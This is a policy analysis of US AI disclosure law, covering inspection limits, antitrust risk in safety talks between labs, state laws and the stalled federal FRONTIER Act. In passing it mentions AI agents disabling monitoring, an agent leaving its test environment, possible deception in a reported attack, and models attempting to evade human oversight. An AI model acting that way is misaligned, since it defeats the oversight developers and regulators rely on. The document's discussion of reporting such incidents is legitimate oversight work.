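The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without suspecting a violation if they show that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan.

The warrant requirement has an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court listed only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels. It struck down a law that let police demand a hotel's guest records on the spot, because the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first.

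The Fourth Amendment exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries is unlikely to apply to AI development, which is more lightly regulated than hotels, and the Supreme Court has held that hotels do not qualify. The unannounced inspections that Brundage and colleagues propose for their highest level of assurance would need the developer's consent or a warrant. Subpoenas avoid this problem because a company can contest them in court before complying.

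Requiring routine reports can also count as a search if the reports are broad enough. In 2019 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over detailed data on its hosts every month. California requires short quarterly summaries, which involve much less data. A state that required every log from a developer's internal agents would face a stronger legal challenge, whereas the Commission's procedural rules already provide for real-time data sharing.

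### Details that help attackers and rivals

Some of the most informative details are also the most dangerous to publish.

| Detail | Who could use it | How it could help them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that got past a model's safeguards | Criminals | They can copy the prompts until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Exact behavior that triggers an alert | Criminals | They can stay just below the trigger |
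| Where the weights are stored and who has access | Thieves and foreign intelligence services | They learn which systems to attack and whom to bribe |
| Test questions on biological weapons | Would-be attackers, other developers | The questions reveal which steps are difficult, and developers can train models on the answers |
| Training methods, data mixtures and failed experiments | Rivals | They avoid the cost of finding out for themselves |

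Most of what the public needs to know is less sensitive. A developer could publish, for example, that outside testers tried 300 times to get help with a weapon and succeeded 12 times. Customers, officials and attackers would all learn that the safeguards failed in 4 percent of attempts, but attackers would not learn how to make them fail.

The danger of disclosing a security detail can also fade. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it. The Securities and Exchange Commission's incident rule lets a company leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response, and the US attorney general can delay a disclosure for national security reasons. SB 53 sets no time limit on security redactions, so a developer can keep a detail redacted long after fixing the weakness. Legislators could improve the law by requiring developers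 to review each security redaction after a fixed period.

Confidential filing reduces the risk but gives hackers a new target. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept security plans for chemical plants, though CISA found no evidence that they had copied the plans. Officials can also release filings by mistake. California accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential forms online, as the Supreme Court noted in 2021 when it struck down the state's rule on charities' donor lists. An agency should therefore request the most sensitive material only when needed, and read some of it on the developer's own systems.

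### Competition law and safety talks

Developers could learn about many dangers faster from each other than from a regulator. If one company finds that its agents can disable a common type of monitoring, its rivals' agents may be able to do the same. But the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and lawyers worry that competitors who meet to share safety findings might also discuss other matters that could lead to such agreements.

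Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", under which they weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Sharing information about a security flaw would probably pass. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it resembles a deal to limit output, which courts usually condemn without a detailed inquiry. Good intentions do not excuse such a deal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument for assuming that competition itself was harmful.

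In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said there was no need to wait for an exemption.

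Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide, as *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports. They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, which would give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking for an exemption.

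It is difficult for the plaintiffs to prove that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behavior by competitors is not enough on its own, and several executives publicly welcoming an essay falls short of an agreement. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees at several labs, about the pressure not to slow down alone. But that statement asked for government support, and competition law generally allows companies to lobby the government together.

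Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage companies from cooperating, because plaintiffs who win receive triple damages. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month and a court finds that an illegal agreement made their subscriptions worth 5 percent less for a year. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the full award from any one of the companies in the agreement.

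### Exemption or guidance

Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By September the idea had powerful opponents. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley as saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss it as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

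The dispute is partly about how much the exemption would cover. Amodei asked for conversations to be protected, while Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill aimed at cooperation on security risks. A Lawfare article suggests copying an existing exemption that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. Such an exemption could cover a newly discovered weakness without covering release dates.

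The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the experts who answered a business group's question in November rejected an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

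The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, according to CEI, a free-market advocacy group that wants new guidelines to cover AI safety. The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Guidance, which the experts prefer, does not bind private plaintiffs. Subscribers could still sue over a plan that the Justice Department had approved, although the approval might help persuade a judge that the plan was lawful. A narrow exemption would stop such suits. The case for an exemption limited to technical warnings is stronger than the experts' answers suggest, because most of their objections concern agreements to slow down.

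Mandatory disclosure avoids much of the difficulty with competition law. A developer that reports a weakness to the state because the law requires it has made no agreement with a rival, and officials can then warn other developers without naming the source. But the reports should not become a way for developers to coordinate. If every developer had to publish its release plans for the next six months, each could see whether the others were slowing down. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice keeps such plans in confidential model reports.

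### Designs most likely to survive

A law that divided information by audience would best withstand all of these objections. Developers would publish facts about their products and existing practices, including test results and the names of outside evaluators, in neutral language that doesn't require them to agree with the state about AI risk. They would send incident details and risk assessments to an agency in confidence, under terms set before they filed. Officials who needed more could issue a subpoena, which the company could contest. Officials themselves would pass urgent warnings to other developers.

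SB 53 is fairly close to this design. Its most legally vulnerable part is the published account of catastrophic-risk thresholds, which requires developers to make the most judgments in public. California could reduce the legal risk by letting developers state that they have set no threshold and explain why. AB 2013 needs an exception for trade secrets more than it needs a shorter list of questions. The Illinois audit report is also vulnerable because the company must publish another organization's criticism of it, and courts may be more suspicious of disclosures that undercut a company's own message. If a court objected, Illinois could have the auditor file the report with the state and let officials publish the summary, since the government may express its own views.

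## Why the United States has no federal disclosure law

Since July 2026, Congress has had a detailed bill that would replace the state laws with a single federal statute, but it had not passed the bill by early December. The main obstacle is disagreement over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Most supporters of a national standard want it to replace the state laws, while many people who want strict rules would rather let the states keep writing them.

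### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down, hire an auditor every year, report incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

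OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models belonged at the federal level. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a test based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, which followed a year later, kept the incident reports and the published safety documents but dropped the shutdown duty and the limits on release.

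California has since moved partway back toward outside checks. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Newsom recently signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law contains a shutdown requirement.

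### The failed moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The bill set no federal rules to replace them. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and a compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. House leaders considered attaching it to the annual defense bill, according to a critical report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank (Alvarez, 2025). President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium, according to S&P Global (2025), which also cites a trade group's estimate that a ten-year pause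 would save the federal government $600 billion. That estimate covers all state AI rules, so it doesn't help much in judging what publishing a safety framework costs a developer. Congress left the preemption language out of the defense bill.

### The executive order and its task force

Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband grants. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), the order also directed the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open proceedings on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI. The FCC does not appear to have adopted one. Its authority over AI developers is doubtful because it regulates telephone, broadcast and internet networks.

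An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to strike it down. One argument the order suggests is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. This argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law that affected pig farmers across the country. As of early December 2026, the task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act. The threat of a lawsuit did not stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act within days of the order, or Illinois from passing its law the next year.

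In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a federal AI law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the recommendations would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, along with control over zoning and their own use of AI. Such a law would probably preempt SB 53, which regulates developers directly.

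### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have imposed federal duties, including twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. The 269-page draft also covered data centers, education and fraud. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it would have protected whistleblowers and written CAISI, the government's model-testing center, into law.

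House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed its freeze on state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

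### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier-model part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. One of the Democrats, Scott Peters, said he had supported the June draft so that they could develop it into a better bill (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

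The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years, counting affiliates. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

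The examples below assume that each company has trained a model above the compute threshold.

| Company | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Tier under the state laws | Tier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no product | None | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Start-up with a few customers | $100 million | $2 billion | Frontier developer | Large |
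| Established software company | $2 billion ($700 million last year) | $600 million | Large | Frontier developer |
| Leading AI company | $40 billion | $30 billion | Large | Very large |

The spending test brings in start-ups that the state laws treat as small. But a company must also meet the revenue test, so a laboratory that spent billions but had no revenue would be exempt from the heavier duties.

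The bill's rule for updating the thresholds is a more serious weakness. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to take better algorithms into account, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 already fell below that threshold, and only Congress could bring such models under the law.

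### What developers would disclose

The bill copies much of its disclosure section from the states, including New York's company filings and the annual compliance audit in Illinois. It departs from the state laws on several points:

| Subject | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer decides what to promise on each subject | The Under Secretary also sets minimum requirements |
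| Reportable incidents | Most kinds require death, injury or a catastrophe | Any loss of control of a frontier model, and any unauthorized access to its weights |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
| Risks from internal use | A summary of any assessment the developer makes | A summary of an assessment, by default at least every three months |
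| Redacted publications | The developer keeps the full version | The developer sends the full version to the Under Secretary |
| False statements | The ban covers any materially false statement about catastrophic risk | The ban covers only knowing falsehoods in transparency reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
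| Who can sue | The state's own attorney general | The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opts in |

The bill's biggest improvement is its wider definition of an incident. If OpenAI's research model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the company would have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, whether or not the agents had deceived anyone. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that an agent that briefly left its test environment was never out of control.

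The federal penalties would also accrue daily, so a large developer that left its framework unpublished for 200 days could owe $200 million, compared with perhaps $1 million in California. Unlike the state penalties, they would apply to smaller frontier developers too.

Federal minimum requirements could fix the main weakness of SB 53, which lets a company limit its obligations by promising little. The sponsors' summary (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*) describes these minimums as binding on frameworks. But the section of the bill that requires developers to publish a framework does not mention the minimums, and the penalties apply only to violations of that section. A developer with a weak framework could use this omission to contest a fine, though Congress could fix it by adding one sentence to the bill.

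The federal ban on false statements would be weaker than California's. If an executive played down a model's dangers in a blog post, California could sue under SB 53, but the federal ban would not apply.

### Licensed verifiers

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer followed its own rules. At least every six months, it would send a full report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on the response.

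The public would get a redacted copy. If federal or state officials thought the company had removed too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions, a check that the state laws do not provide.

Verifiers would judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass, even though many people would find that risk unacceptable. The bill has no method for measuring the benefits. It also allows a very profitable model to be more dangerous than a less useful one.

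Verifiers could lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity might attract firms to a market with few qualified examiners while weakening their reason to be strict. The company would also still choose its verifier.

The assessments would be slow to start. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. Companies would have a year to hire a verifier, counted from the day the first one with capacity got its license. If that happened in January 2028, a developer could wait until January 2029. The duty would never begin if no organization qualified for a license.

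### Emergency orders

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

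The Secretary would have to publish the final orders, with redactions, so the public would learn of at least the most serious cases. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would leave the government with fewer options if the procedure proved too slow.

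### Which state laws would survive

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. In their summary, the sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as targets. California could argue that duties already in force are not "new", and a court would have to decide whether the sponsors' stated aim outweighs that reading.

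California's SB 813 would probably be displaced too, because it concerns outside assessment. AB 2013, the training-data law, would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk. General laws, such as those California is using to sue OpenAI, would probably survive as well. The states' whistleblower protections also seem likely to remain, since the bill displaces rules about what a developer discloses rather than what its employees do. Those protections matter because the FRONTIER Act, unlike the June draft, has none of its own.

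Preemption has no delayed start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin a year later. During that year, California might be unable to enforce SB 53's framework duty, and no federal duty would have replaced it. Congress could avoid this gap by preempting each state duty only when its federal equivalent takes effect.

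The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the FRONTIER Act has no sunset. A sunset would force Congress to revisit the law and would give industry a reason to support improvements. Without one, states would remain preempted until Congress acted, even if the federal rules became outdated.

### The talks that stalled

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no further action by early September, and there appears to have been none since. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

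The summer's incidents changed the tone in Washington. In early September Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI safety bill. According to LaCasse, people with knowledge of the negotiations told the news site Semafor that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction, had largely motivated the bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was now urging members of Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. On 16 September Rep. Lori Trahan and another Democrat, Don Beyer, led an appeal to House leaders, which Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) describes as bipartisan.

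By then Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the midterm elections, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day. Two weeks later the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that his committee could take up a bill only after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

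The White House has preferred its voluntary scheme for early access to models, but it has not published the scheme's details. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates on the left and right asked for them, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for them under federal public-records law.

### Competing proposals

Other federal proposals differ in what developers would have to disclose and to whom. A House bill from June 2026 focuses on dangerous model behavior and would require developers to report models' attempts to evade human oversight. The government would receive warnings earlier than it does under SB 53, but the bill would reveal less about a company's general safety practices.

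A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes furthest in giving officials information. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The government would no longer have to rely on a company's summary, but it would have to protect some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

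Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a duty of care that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Such a duty leads to disclosure mainly after harm occurs, when a lawsuit reveals what the company knew. It could still encourage developers to document their safety work in advance, since they would need evidence that they had been careful.

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and the bill leaked in October. It would let evaluators work without a license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The public would have less assurance than under the FRONTIER Act that an evaluator was competent and independent. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic admitted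 that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough".

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticized SB 53 as a federal model, wants developers to disclose how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. None of the three state laws requires this. With this information, officials could see that progress was about to speed up even if no single model had yet crossed a danger threshold. Companies would need a common way to measure AI's contribution, because the share of code that AI writes may be a poor measure of how much it speeds up research.

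### Why Congress has not acted

The dispute over preemption is the main reason the United States has no federal disclosure law. The 2025 moratorium failed when it offered states nothing in return, and the June draft met strong opposition even though it offered federal duties. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), from the free-market group TechFreedom, argues that preemption will need bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. By contrast, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. The act did not ask states to give up their own protections. It is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August.

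Both sides also had reasons to wait. Each new state law makes a single federal standard more attractive to industry, so supporters of strict rules could expect better terms later. Democrats who expected to win the midterms could hope to write the bill themselves.

The president's opposition matters almost as much, because Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes Trump as still opposed to regulation in mid-September. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he told foreign leaders in November, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

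Industry money has made it politically riskier to support strict rules. Super PACs (political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) tied to OpenAI's investors campaigned against Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). But the industry is divided. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both now say they want a federal law, so lobbying has probably influenced the terms of such a law more than the question of whether to have one.

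Fear of losing ground to China is a weaker reason to reject disclosure. Writing reports takes a developer little time compared with training a model, and China's own filing process takes about two months. The fear is a stronger reason to oppose emergency orders, which could halt an American model while Chinese developers carried on, and to oppose publishing technical details that a foreign rival could use.

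Committee rivalries probably slow bills down but don't determine whether they pass. Two House committees would have to handle the FRONTIER Act. Some House Democrats want a select committee on AI with subpoena power, but LaCasse notes that colleagues on committees that already oversee AI might resist it.

Some legislators also distrust early rules because a statute can outlast the technology it describes. This was a better reason for delay in 2023 than it is now, because lawmakers can now study a law that has been in force for almost a year. They had high hopes for AI legislation in the last Congress too, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the center-right think tank AEI, treats transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three state laws. Congress could adopt that core without predicting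 much about future models.

### The case for and against a federal mandate

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue that one federal standard would protect the public everywhere and spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states. Those rules differ little so far, because the three state frontier laws follow one template. A better argument is that a federal agency could do more with the information developers disclose. It could compare a confidential report with classified intelligence, draw on CAISI's tests and warn developers in every state about the same weakness. LawAI supports a federal law for national security reasons, provided that it displaces less state law.

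A federal law has opponents at both ends of the political spectrum. Trump and his allies worry about burdening an industry that competes with China. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, warns in *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* that a weak federal standard can work like a moratorium by stopping states from passing strict ones.

AI Now's objection is harder to answer. California law already requires the largest American developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and anyone in the country can read what they publish. A federal law with permanent preemption would have to be clearly better than the state laws to be worth passing. The FRONTIER Act is better on incident reports, penalties and outside verification, but it is worse on false statements and its compute threshold can only rise. It would be a good replacement for the state laws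 if its start date left no gap, officials could lower the threshold, and preemption expired after a set period. As written, it risks locking in a standard that covers fewer models each year.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to remain a patchwork but considers a federal standard possible. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht had advised anyone who wanted AI legislation to prepare for the months right after the midterms, before the next primary campaigns begin. Even with Democratic majorities, a law that left every state rule in place would be hard to pass, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and the president's signature.
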